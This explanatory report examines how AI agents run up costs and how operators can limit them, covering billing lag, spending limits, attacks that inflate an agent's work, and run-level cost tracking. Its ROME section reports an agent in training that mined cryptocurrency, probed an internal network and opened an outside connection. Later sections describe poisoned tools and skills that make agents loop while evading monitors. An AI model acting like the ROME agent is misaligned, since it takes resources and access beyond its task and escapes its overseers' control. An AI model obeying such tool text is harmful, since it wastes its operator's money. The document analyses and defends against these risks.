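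There are reasons to be suspicious. On the first day, before any mention of a bill, a member said the talk of deadlines and AWS sounded like a scam, but couldn't see what anyone would gain. The request for donations suggests a possible motive. AWS also normally bills monthly, so a card charge within a day would be unusual, although AWS can charge earlier when it thinks an account might not pay.

On the other hand, someone who made up the bill would have had little reason to report later that AWS had cut it by 71%. The agent also behaved in public as a real, badly supervised agent might. The case seems to be good evidence of what an agent may choose to rent, but weak evidence of how much that choice cost. The rental price and the delay in AWS's billing data don't depend on the operator's honesty.

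### Why a budget alert comes too late

Billing lag is the time between spending money and seeing the charge in the cost records. AWS has to collect usage from many services and apply prices and discounts before it can show a cost. Its cost-reporting tool, Cost Explorer, can be up to 24 hours behind, according to InfoQ.

An AWS budget notifies the customer when costs pass some share of an amount the customer has set. It relies on billing data, which AWS updates at least once a day. According to AWS's guide to budgets, the budget information itself is updated up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. Depending on the timing of these updates, an operator may get the email fairly soon after spending passes the threshold or a day later, and may not read it right away.

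The cost of the wait depends on how fast the agent spends:

**extra spending = spending per hour × hours until someone acts**

If the DN42 bill had built up evenly over 24 hours, it would have grown by about $272 an hour, and a $50 budget would have run out after 11 minutes.

| Agent | Spending per hour | Extra spending in 8 hours | Extra spending in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle OpenClaw agent, from the earlier example | $0.24 | $1.92 | $5.76 |
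| Five m8g.12xlarge machines | $10.77 | $86 | $259 |
| DN42 agent, if the reported bill is right | $272 | $2,177 | $6,531 |

Budget alerts therefore work well for a slow, steady cost. An operator with an idle OpenClaw agent on a cloud account could learn about the spending a day late and lose less than $6. The accounting agent spent $50,000 in under an hour, so an alert delayed by several hours would have arrived after the loop ended.

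AWS can also act automatically when a budget runs out, such as by applying a policy that forbids certain services. InfoQ points out that these actions depend on the same delayed data. A policy that forbids new machines would also leave existing ones running. Alerts based on a forecast of the month's spending can arrive before the budget runs out, but a forecast made from yesterday's data can't include spending by an agent that started this morning.

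DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, sends alerts within an hour after spending crosses a threshold, so the delay isn't inherent in cloud computing. The DN42 agent would have spent about $272 in an hour.

Even with faster billing data, automatic cut-offs could act on wrong figures. In July 2026, a fault in AWS's billing system showed some customers estimates in the billions of dollars, and nocode.tech's *AI Infrastructure Is a House of Cards* warned that the error could have triggered budget actions that shut down working systems.

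AWS logs each machine launch in CloudTrail within minutes. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends alerts on launches of large machines. If such an alert had reached the DN42 operator within 15 minutes, and the operator had deleted the five machines immediately, the rental would have cost $2.69. The alert would also have come early enough to prevent most of the duplicates.

A launch alert is sent only when a machine starts, though, and a running machine can send terabytes of data without triggering another alert. If data transfer made up most of the DN42 bill, the operator could have avoided those charges only by responding to the first alert.

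Schmidt also recommends blocking expensive machine types in advance, and argues that restricting an agent to small machines limits the damage. This is only partly true, because the price depends on the total number of processors. Renting 240 machines with one processor each would cost about as much as renting the five large ones. An agent that keeps reapplying a template could rent that many unintentionally, so a rule about size also needs a limit on the number of machines.

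Companies can also refuse a request before it costs anything. Cloudflare's *Control AI costs with spend limits* (2026) describes a gateway that blocks model calls once a dollar budget is used up. The gateway wouldn't have stopped the DN42 agent from renting machines, because those orders went to AWS rather than to a model.

InfoQ compares the DN42 case with one in which someone used a small agency's stolen AWS keys to run up $14,000 in a day. The causes were quite different, but in both cases the account holder learned of the spending afterward, from a charge.

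### A balance that refills itself

Some providers avoid billing lag by charging in advance. The customer buys credit, each call reduces it, and calls stop when it runs out. An agent can therefore waste no more than the customer has already paid.

Automatic top-up removes this protection. *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the case of Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, who had spent a weekend building software with Claude and continued from his phone at dinner. His usage dashboard showed that the session had cost him $1,000. He had set his balance to refill by that amount whenever it ran out, so the provider had charged his card without asking again.

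Many of Maxio's staff have spending limits and need approval to exceed them. Jenkins had no limit, though he told Lichtenberg that he was near the top of the company's internal ranking of AI spending.

The refill was designed use because Jenkins had chosen the amount and the trigger, but how soon the balance ran out depended on the work. He blamed much of the waste on the agent's mistakes, but also on his own habit of approving one suggestion after another until the project had gone in a direction he didn't want. This case is milder than DN42 because Jenkins was taking part in the session, had a dashboard that showed the cost, and called the amount annoying rather than serious.

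Automatic top-up is useful because an agent that runs out of credit halfway through a task may leave the work unfinished after the operator has paid for the first half. For someone who is working on a Saturday and would approve the next payment anyway, a pause is only a nuisance. But the setting also approves every later payment, including those for work the operator would have stopped.

The lack of a limit on total spending matters more than the size of each refill. With $50 refills, Jenkins would have had 20 charges on his card by the time spending reached $1,000, and he might have noticed one of them earlier. But an unattended agent would have spent the same amount whatever the refill size.

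An account can have both automatic top-up and a monthly spending limit. Anthropic lets the owners of a team account set a limit for the whole organisation and, in some organisations, for each member. When a member reaches their own limit, their paid extra usage pauses until the end of the month.

Jenkins responded mainly by making each task cheaper, which doesn't limit the total bill for a weekend. He moved simple work to cheaper models and installed a tool that makes the agent reply in short, blunt sentences. He estimated that the tool cuts token use by 70%. That figure is hard to reconcile with the earlier measurements of coding agents, in which nearly all the tokens were input, though shorter replies can still save some money.

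### Limits that any team member could raise

Cursor, a widely used AI coding program, had spending limits that stopped usage, but by default anyone on a team could change them. The security company OX Security discovered this in its own office and described it in *Two Clicks to $1M*. A new developer used up the team's monthly Cursor budget in a few hours. After he was notified that he had exceeded the limit, he found in his settings that he could raise the whole team's limit to more than $1 million, even though he wasn't an administrator. The administrator received no notification.

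The budget worked as intended up to that point, since the developer learned the same day that it was spent. Its weakness was that the person who reached the limit could remove it. Many administrators would not have expected this, because according to Cursor's documentation administrators could increase the limit, and there was no mention that others could too.

OX Security also complained that spending protections were off by default, according to ITPro's December 2025 article *Developer accidentally spends company’s entire Cursor budget in one sitting*. It made a similar complaint about Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. AWS replied that this was not a security issue and that customers could control spending with quotas and budgets. Quotas restrict use as it happens, but budgets have the lag described above.

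OX Security sells security products, and the headline figure of $1 million is the limit that the developer could have set, not an amount that anyone spent. The company doesn't say how large a budget he actually used up, so the accident may have been small. OX Security also showed that an outsider could exploit the same weakness.

The company found that Anthropic and OpenAI did better because ordinary users could not change the limits and customers had to prepay for credit. Jenkins's weekend shows how easily a customer can undo the protection that prepayment gives.

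### What Cursor has changed since

OX Security told Cursor about the problem on December 3, 2025. Two days later, Cursor changed the spending limits on individual users of its Teams plans into alerts that don't block anything, according to its *Team admins now can control spend alerts and limits*. The timing suggests that Cursor had planned the change before it heard from OX Security.

Some customers objected. One wrote in a 2026 discussion on Cursor's forum, *Set each member's usage quota in the team version*, that warnings were meaningless to them and that they wanted a restriction. Cursor's staff answered that the team-wide limit was still a hard limit, but that limits for individual members would not return to Teams plans soon. One person's agent could therefore use up the whole team's budget.

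In May 2026, Cursor began letting larger customers on Enterprise plans replace hard limits with soft ones (*Model controls, spend management, and usage analytics*). Cursor (2026) announced in June that its dashboard would show users how close they were to their limits. This doesn't help a user whose agent is working overnight, because someone has to be looking at the dashboard to see the warning.

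SpaceX bought Cursor that same month, according to The Stack, and Cursor now sells a plan without the flaw, called The X Subscription. On this plan, only administrators can change the team's monthly limit or its automatic top-up, according to Cursor's *Spend limits*. The limit is also independent of the top-up, so paid usage stops at the limit even if there is credit left. With a limit like this, Jenkins could have kept his automatic refills and still set a monthly maximum.

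On older plans, any member can still change the team's limit unless an administrator has turned on "Only Admins Can Edit Usage Settings". Cursor's *Members, Roles, and Seat Types* states that ordinary members have no access to billing settings, which could easily lead an administrator on an older plan to think the team is safe. On the new plan, a customer who leaves the limit empty still has no cap, which is the other default that OX Security criticised.

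Cursor warns that usage can briefly exceed a spending limit before the system reacts, though this lag is apparently much shorter than the one at AWS. On older plans, Cursor credits the customer for the excess and bills only up to the limit, but it may charge for that excess if the customer raises the limit during the same billing period.

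## ROME: a model in training that used its servers to mine cryptocurrency

A spending limit like Cursor's works only if somebody charges for each use. In December 2025, a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an agent in training had used the team's graphics processors (GPUs) to mine cryptocurrency, which means running calculations that earn digital money. The team had already set the GPUs aside for training, so the mining probably reduced training capacity more than it added to the team's bill. *Let It Flow* (2025), a long technical paper about a model called ROME, describes the incident in only a few paragraphs.

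Of the cases so far, ROME is the strongest candidate for emergent use, meaning consumption that no setting or instruction called for. The DN42 agent rented far too many machines, but it did so for a scan its operator wanted, and the accounting agent was still trying to correct the ledger. According to the ROME team, no task called for mining or required it. But the team published very little of what it saw, and a later statement, apparently from the same group, describes the task differently.

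### How ROME learned by using tools

ROME is an open-source model for coding and other multi-step work. Its developers built three programs to train it. iFlow CLI runs the agent loop, ROCK supplies sandboxes (isolated environments where the agent's commands run), and ROLL does the training.

The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. ROME attempted a task, such as fixing a bug, using the same kind of loop as Codex. Tests then checked the work, and ROME received a reward only if every test passed. ROLL adjusted the model after each batch, making it more likely to act as it had in the successful attempts. The team used about 2,000 tasks of moderate difficulty, chosen from about 60,000 candidates.

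A model trained this way runs its own commands on real machines while its behaviour is still changing. One attempt can last several minutes, and ROCK can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, so nobody could follow the commands as they run.

### From a firewall alert to the model's logs

Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals, so the team compared the alert times with its training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with specific attempts in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the model's logs showed the agent starting the steps that led to it. In the most serious instance,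 the agent had opened a connection to an outside computer that could have allowed remote access to the server.

Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that the behaviour did not appear during training. This seems to be a misreading. The team wrote that the first warning came from the firewall, not from its training curves, which track how well the model is learning.

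A firewall can detect mining because miners usually connect to a mining pool, a service that hands out the calculations and shares the earnings. Alibaba Cloud tells customers who find a miner on a server to look for the pool's address in the firewall settings. A firewall alert doesn't depend on a bill or on the agent's own report, and it is harder to switch off than a monitor on the server. The security company Trend Micro found malware on Alibaba Cloud servers that removed the security program before installing a miner, and warned that the owners might learn of the miner only from the bill.

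Network alerts work well for mining partly because criminals do so much of it that firewalls are set up to detect it. They would miss most other waste. Ash's two endless scripts, for instance, sent nothing across a network, and a heartbeat with a long history looks like any other call to the model.

An alert also doesn't identify the attempt that caused it. If 1,000 sandboxes were running at the time, every alert would coincide with 1,000 attempts. To link an alert to one of them, the team also needed to know which machine the traffic came from and what the agent had done there. The logs may well contain this information, but the team published neither the logs nor the number of alerts.

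### What the mining cost

The team wrote that the mining took computing power from training and raised operating costs, but did not say how many processors, hours or attempts were involved. Suppose a miner took over eight GPUs that each rent for $2 an hour. A ten-minute attempt would waste $2.67, so losing $1,000 would take about 375 attempts. A miner that kept running after the attempt ended would waste $384 a day. The incident may therefore have cost less than one of the larger OpenClaw bills, and the outside connection was probably the greater danger.

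### Resources as a means to other goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that capable AI systems would tend to acquire resources whatever their goals were. Money, computing power and access to other machines help with almost any goal, from proving theorems to running a shop, so a system that plans well enough will try to get more of them without being asked, unless its goal or constraints rule it out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later named this pattern instrumental convergence, because agents with very different goals converge on the same means.

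Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected ROME with this idea, and the team called the events "instrumental side effects" of tool use. That phrase is hard to interpret, because something instrumental is a means to an end and a side effect is not.

The case for the connection is that the agent reportedly obtained computing power, a way to earn money and a link to the outside world, all of which the argument predicts, even though its prompt mentioned none of them.

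It is hard to see how mining could have increased ROME's reward, which depended on passing tests. Each attempt ended long before the earnings could pay for anything, and the next one started in a fresh environment. Nothing in the team's description of the reward supports Live Science's suggestion that the agent mined in order to score higher.

A defender of the argument could reply that the agent had picked up a general habit of gathering resources and applied it where it was useless. That is possible, but it is a weaker claim than Omohundro's, which is about systems that acquire resources because they have worked out that resources will help, rather than out of habit.

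Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) provide some direct evidence on whether reinforcement learning makes models behave this way. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, they tested saved versions of the open model OLMo-3 from successive stages of training. Like ROME, OLMo-3 learned from rewards that a program can check. They looked for behaviour that included acquiring resources, deception and resisting oversight. The rate of this behaviour rose from 25.0% before reinforcement learning to 46.1% early on, then fell to 11.8% by the end. In preliminary results for the 32-billion-parameter version, the rate also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

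These results are evidence against a steady tendency to seek resources, at least in that model. They also suggest that a team could see this behaviour partway through training and find much less of it in the finished model. The ROME team doesn't say when in training the mining happened, so readers can't check whether it fits this pattern.

### Accidental reward

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a useless action if the action happens to occur in successful attempts. Suppose that the model starts a miner in 1 of every 100 attempts, and that mining makes no difference to the tests. In the simplest form of this training, a successful attempt makes every choice in it more likely, and rare choices get a bigger push. Measured on the log-odds of mining, a success with mining adds 0.99 and a success without it subtracts 0.01. Over 100 successful attempts:

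**1 × 0.99 − 99 × 0.01 = 0**

On average, training therefore wouldn't make mining more likely, though it could for a while by chance. The team's method is more complicated and gives more credit to later steps, but that doesn't obviously favour mining. If the miner slowed the agent's real work, training would tend to discourage mining.

Outside connections, however, can help an agent cheat. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes coding agents in training that downloaded the original source code from GitHub, a public code-sharing site, instead of solving the task. Many of ROME's tasks also came from GitHub repositories, so its training may have rewarded connecting to the internet. ROME's team removed tasks that relied on unstable outside services and hid the test files until scoring, but neither step would necessarily stop an agent from downloading a published fix. Attempts to fetch such fixes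 could explain some of the network traffic, but not the mining.

This assumes that the agent was ROME, but the passage about the incident never names the agent. According to the passage, the incident happened while the team was generating trajectories, which are records of an agent's attempts. Much of the team's training data consisted of trajectories from other models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and Anthropic's Claude. The passage also attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, but if one of the other models did the mining, ROME's rewards did not cause it.

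### Imitation, intruders and infected packages

The agent may have copied mining commands from its training data. The team trained ROME on about a million code repositories and on tasks built from terminal sessions in developer forums, which covered debugging and system administration. Cryptocurrency miners are a common problem on rented servers, so this material probably includes commands for installing, finding and removing them. Live Science also suggests training data as a possible source. A model could reproduce these commands without any plan to earn money. Searching the data for them would be an easy way to test this explanation.

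People also install miners on machines that don't belong to them. QOSHE's *The curious case of the AI bot that went rogue* (2026), a copy of a column from the Australian newspaper The Age, mentions people investigated for mining at a Texas school district and at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology. An intruder or an employee could have done the same at Alibaba. The timing counts against this, because a hidden miner would normally keep running whether or not an agent was executing code.

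An infected software package is harder to rule out. The team drew tasks from more than 20,000 repositories, and coding agents often install packages as part of a task. If one package contained a miner, the miner would start when the agent ran the installation command. The alert would coincide with a tool call logged as the agent's, and no prompt would mention mining. Malicious software also often searches the internal network and opens a connection for its owner, so an infected package could account for everything the firewall detected.

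The team says the agent set up the outside connection itself. If the logs contain the agent's commands for doing so, that would be strong evidence that an infected package wasn't the cause. Readers who can't see the logs have to trust that the team could distinguish a command that starts a miner from one that installs a package containing a miner.

### A later account of the task

The paper attracted little attention until March 2026, when Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported the incident. Neither the team nor Alibaba responded to Axios before publication. At about the same time, an account on X called FutureLab2025 posted an explanation. The name fits Taotian Future Living Lab, which Alibaba's page for the ROLL program, *ROLL*, lists as one of the two groups that develop it.

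According to the post, a model had to investigate unusually high processor use on a server during a security audit. It went beyond the task and simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process. The post added that everything happened inside an isolated sandbox, that monitoring caught it immediately, and that the incident would serve as a negative example in future training.

This makes the choice of mining much easier to explain. Alibaba Cloud tells customers who suspect an infection to look for unknown processes with high processor use. A model that needed an example of such a process could easily think of a miner. The mining would still be emergent, because the task was to investigate, not to start a new miner. But like the DN42 agent's oversized machines, it would be a bad way of doing the job, and it would give almost no support to the argument about resources.

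The post is hard to reconcile with the paper, though. The team had described behaviour outside the intended sandbox, recurring violations, and a connection to an outside address. It had also first treated the alerts as an ordinary security incident, which would be odd if a monitor had identified the problem at once. A simulated miner also has no need to contact a mining pool. The post may describe only one of several episodes, or a different incident. Alibaba's list of updates to ROLL, which runs to June 2026, includes the paper's release but no correction or further detail.

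| Explanation | Kind of use | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wanted resources | Emergent | The agent's written reasoning, and who could spend the coins |
| Accidental reward | Emergent | How often mining occurred as training went on |
| Imitation of training data | Emergent | Mining commands in the data |
| Intruder or employee | Induced | Logins and processes outside the sandboxes |
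| Infected package | Induced | The packages that the agent installed |
| Simulated miner for an audit | Emergent, in service of a task | The task prompt |

The team's description of the incident includes none of these records. The simulated miner seems the most plausible explanation for the mining, because it comes from an account that appears to belong to the developers and includes a reason for the choice, but it doesn't explain the outside connection.

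### What the team changed

The team responded by creating new training data. It collected, bought and generated examples of unsafe situations, then hid them in the prompts, code repositories and tools of ordinary tasks. In one type of task, the agent was meant to edit code but could take a shortcut by changing protected system files. The team paired these tasks with examples of safe solutions for later training. Its account of the incident gives no figures for how often the unsafe behaviour occurred before or after.

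Axios and Live Science also report that the team tightened the agent's restrictions, but the paper's passage about the incident mentions only the new data. ROCK could already limit each sandbox's network access, and the team doesn't explain how the traffic got out. If the sandboxes had been able to connect only to approved addresses, a miner started by the agent, an intruder or a package could still have used the processors, but it couldn't have reached its mining pool.

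## Attacks that make an agent waste its owner's money

One possible explanation for ROME's mining is an infected software package, which would have used Alibaba's processors to earn money for somebody else. Other attacks only make an agent do far more work than its task needs, and the operator pays for the extra model calls. The DN42 members tried this by hand when they gave the scanning agent pointless calculations, and researchers have built tools that automate it.

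This is induced use, but it looks much like an agent overspending on its own. Each call is a valid request from the operator's agent for a tool the operator has allowed, and the task may still end with the right answer. Only the total is abnormal, and an operator can't recognize that without knowing the normal total.

### A tool that prolongs the work

In *Beyond Max Tokens* (January 2026), Zhou, Zheng and colleagues showed how an outside tool can make an agent waste its owner's money. They altered the MCP servers that supplied the agent's tools, changing the text that a tool showed to the agent but not the model, the user's question or the tool's final answer. The new text led the agent to call the tool several times, writing long, useless output each time, before the tool released its answer. An automatic search tried many wordings and kept those that cost the most while still letting the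 agent complete its task.

Earlier attacks of this kind mostly worked within a single reply, so the maximum length of a reply limited the cost. When an attack spans several calls, that maximum applies to each call separately.

Zhou and colleagues tested six models on 464 questions from two public collections. Each question normally needs one tool. The table gives the average output per question for one collection.

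| Model | Normal output tokens | Output tokens under attack | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 87 | 57,255 | 658 |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 157 | 68,464 | 436 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 195 | 77,052 | 395 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 389 | 67,656 | 174 |
| Seed-32B | 950 | 90,298 | 95 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 770 | 67,585 | 88 |

The paper's headline figure of 658 is the ratio of tokens written under attack to tokens written in a normal run, so it depends on both. Mistral Large wrote the fewest tokens of any model under attack and has the highest ratio only because it normally answers in 87 tokens. The operator is billed for the total number of tokens. At Claude Opus 5.5's output price, the attacked runs would cost between $1.15 and $1.81 per question, plus the cost of input tokens.

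The paper describes success under attack as close to normal, which is true of some models. Llama-3.3 fell from 98.1% to 96.2% on the other collection, but Llama-DeepSeek fell from 95.4% to 76.3% on the collection in the table. The figures under attack include only runs in which the attack worked and the answer was right, so in some of the other runs the attack may have failed and the answer may still have been right.

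In tests by Zhou and colleagues, no monitor flagged more than 3% of the attacked runs. The researchers asked the models whether their own behaviour looked suspicious, and gave the full exchanges to two safety models. The safety models look for harmful content, and a long, dull exchange with a tool contains none. Caps on tokens and tool calls limited the cost but didn't reveal the attack, which tended to use up whatever the cap allowed.

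All of this happened in a simulator with canned tool results, and the agents had no other tools they could use to get around the altered one.

### Clawdrain and its two sets of figures

In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Feng and Wang (2026) tried a similar attack on a working OpenClaw installation with real API charges. They replaced a skill that fetches the latest BBC headline with a version that required the agent to do extra rounds of work first. An operator could pick up such a skill from OpenClaw's public registry, which holds more than 5,700 third-party skills.

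The first version of the paper, from March 2026, used one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and apparently one run at each of three strengths. The factors below follow from the token counts it reports.

| Skill | Output tokens | Total context | Output factor | Context factor | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 425 | 28,000 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Mild attack | 14,000 | 125,000 | 33 | 4.5 | Yes |
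| Medium attack | 14,000 | 190,000 | 33 | 6.8 | Yes |
| Strong attack | 28,000 | 249,000 | 66 | 8.9 | No |

The ninefold increase that a later paper cites is the last row, a single failed run with Gemini. The revised version of *Clawdrain* reports median increases in input of 2.74 to 16.40 times across three models, hence the "up to 16 times" in its conclusion. These results don't contradict the ninefold increase, which measures total context in one run rather than input over repeated runs. Neither figure is a good single estimate of how much such an attack costs.

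Some of the first version's numbers are rough. It lists a factor of about 6 for the mild attack, but its own totals give 4.5. It also reports the same output for the mild and medium attacks, even though the medium attack required much more.

The real installation that Dong and colleagues tested probably did reduce the damage from the attack, as they conclude, but by much less than their comparison suggests. They compare their sixfold and sevenfold increases with the simulator's increases of 65 to 658 times, but the simulator's figures count output tokens and theirs use a different measure. Counted in output tokens, their own attacks produced increases of 33 and 66 times, and the stronger one matched the low end of the simulator's range.

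### Why the model changes the cost

Gemini found a way around part of the medium attack. It first tried to write the long filler text itself, but made mistakes, and the skill rejected the text. On the third attempt, it wrote a one-line program to produce the text, which the skill's instructions hadn't suggested. A command of about 30 tokens then replaced roughly a thousand tokens of output in each round. This workaround required a model that could identify the filler as something a program could produce, and an agent that could run the program.

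A model therefore affects the bill at several points. One that follows a tool's instructions carefully will do all the extra work, while one that follows them less closely may give up early and cost almost nothing. A model that is better at programming may find a shortcut. What the agent does after giving up also adds to the bill, and was the most expensive part in Dong and colleagues' first experiment.

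The strong attack required more than Gemini could do. After several rejections, the agent concluded that the skill was faulty but kept trying to get the headline. It tried the normal skill, searched the web for other sources, killed stuck processes and went back to the original service. Every fallback made the context longer. The run lasted over 11 minutes, compared with under two for the medium attack, and ended without an answer. The same persistence would be useful if the skill were really broken, and many operators would want an agent that looks for another source.

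If Opus 5.5 used the same numbers of input and output tokens, the normal query would cost about 2 cents and the failed one about 70. The cost rises thirtyfold, far more than the ninefold increase in context, because output tokens are expensive and their number grew the most. One 70-cent loss is small, but if the skill runs on a schedule 48 times a day, the failed queries would cost about $33 a day, or $1,000 a month.

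Running the agent on a schedule also hides the attack. According to Dong and colleagues, an operator using Telegram or Discord sees every tool call, so the filler looks suspicious at once. OpenClaw's terminal view shows only the agent's summaries of its progress, which the skill can influence, and scheduled runs show the operator nothing. Dong and colleagues also point to OpenClaw users who, with no attacker involved, lost 5.7 million tokens overnight to badly configured automations. That is 23 times the context of the most expensive attack in the paper.

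### A $10 bill with a preset price

In September 2026, the security company Forcepoint simulated a different attack, in which a poisoned source keeps giving a research agent more topics to follow. SC Media reports that an agent without limits made 500 tool calls for $10, while a protected agent made one call for 2 cents. The protected agent had a call budget, a limit on levels of subtopics, and a circuit breaker that stops a run when the number of tasks grows too fast.

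Forcepoint arrived at the $10 bill by setting a price of 2 cents per call and stopping the simulation of the "unlimited" agent at 500 calls. If it had stopped at 5,000 calls, the bill would have been $100.

The flat price also leaves out the growth of the context. Suppose instead that the agent starts with 20,000 tokens and each call adds 1,000. Over 500 calls, the formula for a growing context gives:

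**500 × 20,000 + 1,000 × (500 × 499)/2 = 134.75 million input tokens**

At Opus 5.5 prices, that costs $539 without caching and about $29 with it. Forcepoint researcher Jyotika Singh also said that the cost wouldn't grow linearly in a real deployment.

The simulation shows that a breaker can stop this kind of expansion, but it provides less evidence about whether one would be practical for operators. An agent that stops after a single call has probably not done much research, and a legitimate question with many subtopics might trip the same breaker. SC Media's account includes no test with such a question. Forcepoint had not seen this attack in the real world.

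### Why OWASP ranked the risk higher

Forcepoint took its scenario from OWASP's (2026) list of the main security risks for language-model applications, published in August. "Unbounded consumption", or uncontrolled use of a model, rose from tenth place in 2025 to sixth.

The reason given in the 2026 document is that attackers can cause "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves" (quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, 2026). For example, an attacker writes a malicious skill once, but every operator who installs it pays each time it runs. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) lists three things that have made this imbalance worse: models that reason at length, requests that include images or other media, and agents that turn one request into many.

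The previous entry, OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, already included attacks on a victim's budget, but most of its scenarios involved requests that were too numerous, too long or too demanding. It recommended limiting how many requests each user can make, which would do nothing against Clawdrain, where the user asks for one headline. The new edition adds spending caps, circuit breakers and controls that count tokens.

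The higher rank is weaker evidence that attacks have become more common, because a vote among practitioners determined 75% of the ranking and a set of 6,639 classified incidents only 25%. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* attributes the category's rise to the vote, as people began to see the costs on their invoices. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* attributes it to the cost of tackling the problem, which may be a garbled version of the same explanation. The category also covers attacks that take a service offline or copy a model, so its rank doesn't measure wasted money alone.

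### Theft of model access

OWASP's category also includes stolen credentials. A thief obtains a key to the victim's model account, then sends requests from elsewhere or sells the access. This is also induced use, though the victim's agent isn't involved.

Losses in real attacks have been much larger than any in the experiments. According to Help Net Security, Google's threat researchers and Mandiant reported in late 2026 that some victims had run up more than $100,000 in charges in a day, and that bills had reached $1 million. The thief who charged nearly $1 million in model calls to one company did it in less than eight hours, at a rate of about $125,000 an hour, more than twice that of the accounting agent.

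The thief in that case supplied Jet Night, a service that sells unlimited model access for about $60 a month. Google's researchers believe it can make a profit only with stolen keys. The price supports this belief, since the service would need almost 17,000 monthly payments to cover a million dollars' worth of tokens.

According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, victims notice late because many providers bill only at intervals and don't limit how many tokens an account can use. These providers avoid limits so that they don't interrupt customers whose needs vary.

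A circuit breaker inside the agent can't stop the thief's calls, because they never pass through the agent. Even a company that doesn't run agents can be a victim. In several of Mandiant's cases, the AI services were off until the intruders used stolen keys to turn them on.

### Telling an attack from an accident

Stolen access is the easiest kind of attack to recognise if the operator keeps a record of the agent's own calls, because the provider's records will include calls that match no run. Other signs include a service that nobody at the company switched on, or a series of tiny requests before the spending starts. One group used such requests to check whether keys worked without setting off alerts.

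A malicious tool leaves no such mismatch, because the agent did make every call. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's behaviour with a normal baseline. That would catch a 658-fold increase but might miss Clawdrain's sevenfold one, because ordinary runs of one coding task have differed by as much as thirtyfold. A separate baseline for each kind of task would help, since runs that fetch a headline should vary less than runs that fix a bug.

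The text that the tool returned before each extra call is more useful than the total for working out what caused the loop. If the tool reported an error and the agent chose to retry, the loop probably began with the agent. If the text called for another round, the tool prolonged the work. The operator also needs old copies of the tool's description to see whether costs jumped when the wording changed. As a further check, the operator can run the same question with a different tool, which is how Dong and colleagues measured their attack.

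These records can show that the tool is the cause, but they may not show whether anyone meant harm. Some legitimate services require several steps before they release data, and a badly written one might repeatedly reject valid requests. An operator would have to find out who wrote the tool and whether the extra rounds serve any purpose. Either way, the charges look the same on the bill, and removing the tool stops them.

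## Tracing spending to the run that caused it

An operator who suspects that a tool is prolonging an agent's work has to find the calls from the affected run. The provider's bill rarely helps, because it gives totals for an account or an API key (the code that identifies a customer's program to the provider), and one key can serve hundreds of runs. Attribution means assigning each cost to the run, agent, user or setting that caused it. According to a conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), a total shows that spending rose, while attribution identifies the run that caused the increase.

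TokenOps is an open-source system that Microsoft built to track and control what each run costs while the run is in progress.

### Why a gateway sees requests and not runs

Many companies send their agents' model calls through a gateway, a service that can record, price and refuse each call. Microsoft argues that gateways count by the wrong unit because they add up requests under an API key, while an agent's work is a graph of connected calls. The agent retries after a weak result, starts sub-agents and sends its findings to another program over the network. These calls may use different keys, providers and machines, so the gateway receives them as separate requests, and each one looks normal.

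TokenOps links the model calls in a run by giving them all the same identifier. The developer puts a small software wrapper around the program that contacts the model. The wrapper labels every call with its run, agent and step, and records the call's actual cost in a ledger when the reply arrives. The operator can then view the run's cost as a tree, broken down by agent and call.

Microsoft found that a shared run identifier doesn't by itself keep a run within its budget. In its test, a research agent passed its findings to a summarising agent in a separate process. Both used the same run identifier and the same $2 budget, but each process kept its own count, starting from zero. The run could therefore spend $4 while both counts stayed within the limit. The developers fixed this by having both agents write to one shared ledger.

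A gateway could add up costs by run if every request arrived with a run identifier, so Microsoft's criticism of gateways goes a little too far when it says the problem isn't a missing feature. Sometimes a default setting keeps the identifier from reaching the gateway. When tracing is on, Claude Code by default sends an identifier with each model request only if it connects directly to Anthropic, because some intermediary servers reject headers they don't recognise. According to Anthropic, a company with its own gateway has to change a setting. Even then, the gateway wouldn't count purchases like the DN42 agent's machines.

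### One run with three agents

Suppose a buyer asks an agent to compare two suppliers. The parent agent starts a sub-agent for each supplier, and both sub-agents can buy credit reports from an outside service at 50 cents per report. Sub-agent A buys one report and finishes. Sub-agent B buys a report that lacks a figure it needs, so it keeps searching and buys the same report five more times.

In the table, each agent starts with 10,000 tokens of context, and each call adds 2,000 tokens and writes 500. The costs use Claude Opus 5.5 prices with a five-minute cache and assume the cache never expires between calls.

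| Agent | Model calls | Input written to cache | Input read from cache | Output | Model charges | Reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 6 | 20,000 | 70,000 | 3,000 | $0.17 | $0.00 | $0.17 |
| Sub-agent A | 11 | 30,000 | 190,000 | 5,500 | $0.30 | $0.50 | $0.80 |
| Sub-agent B | 41 | 90,000 | 1,960,000 | 20,500 | $1.25 | $3.00 | $4.25 |
| Whole run | 58 | 140,000 | 2,220,000 | 29,000 | $1.72 | $3.50 | $5.22 |

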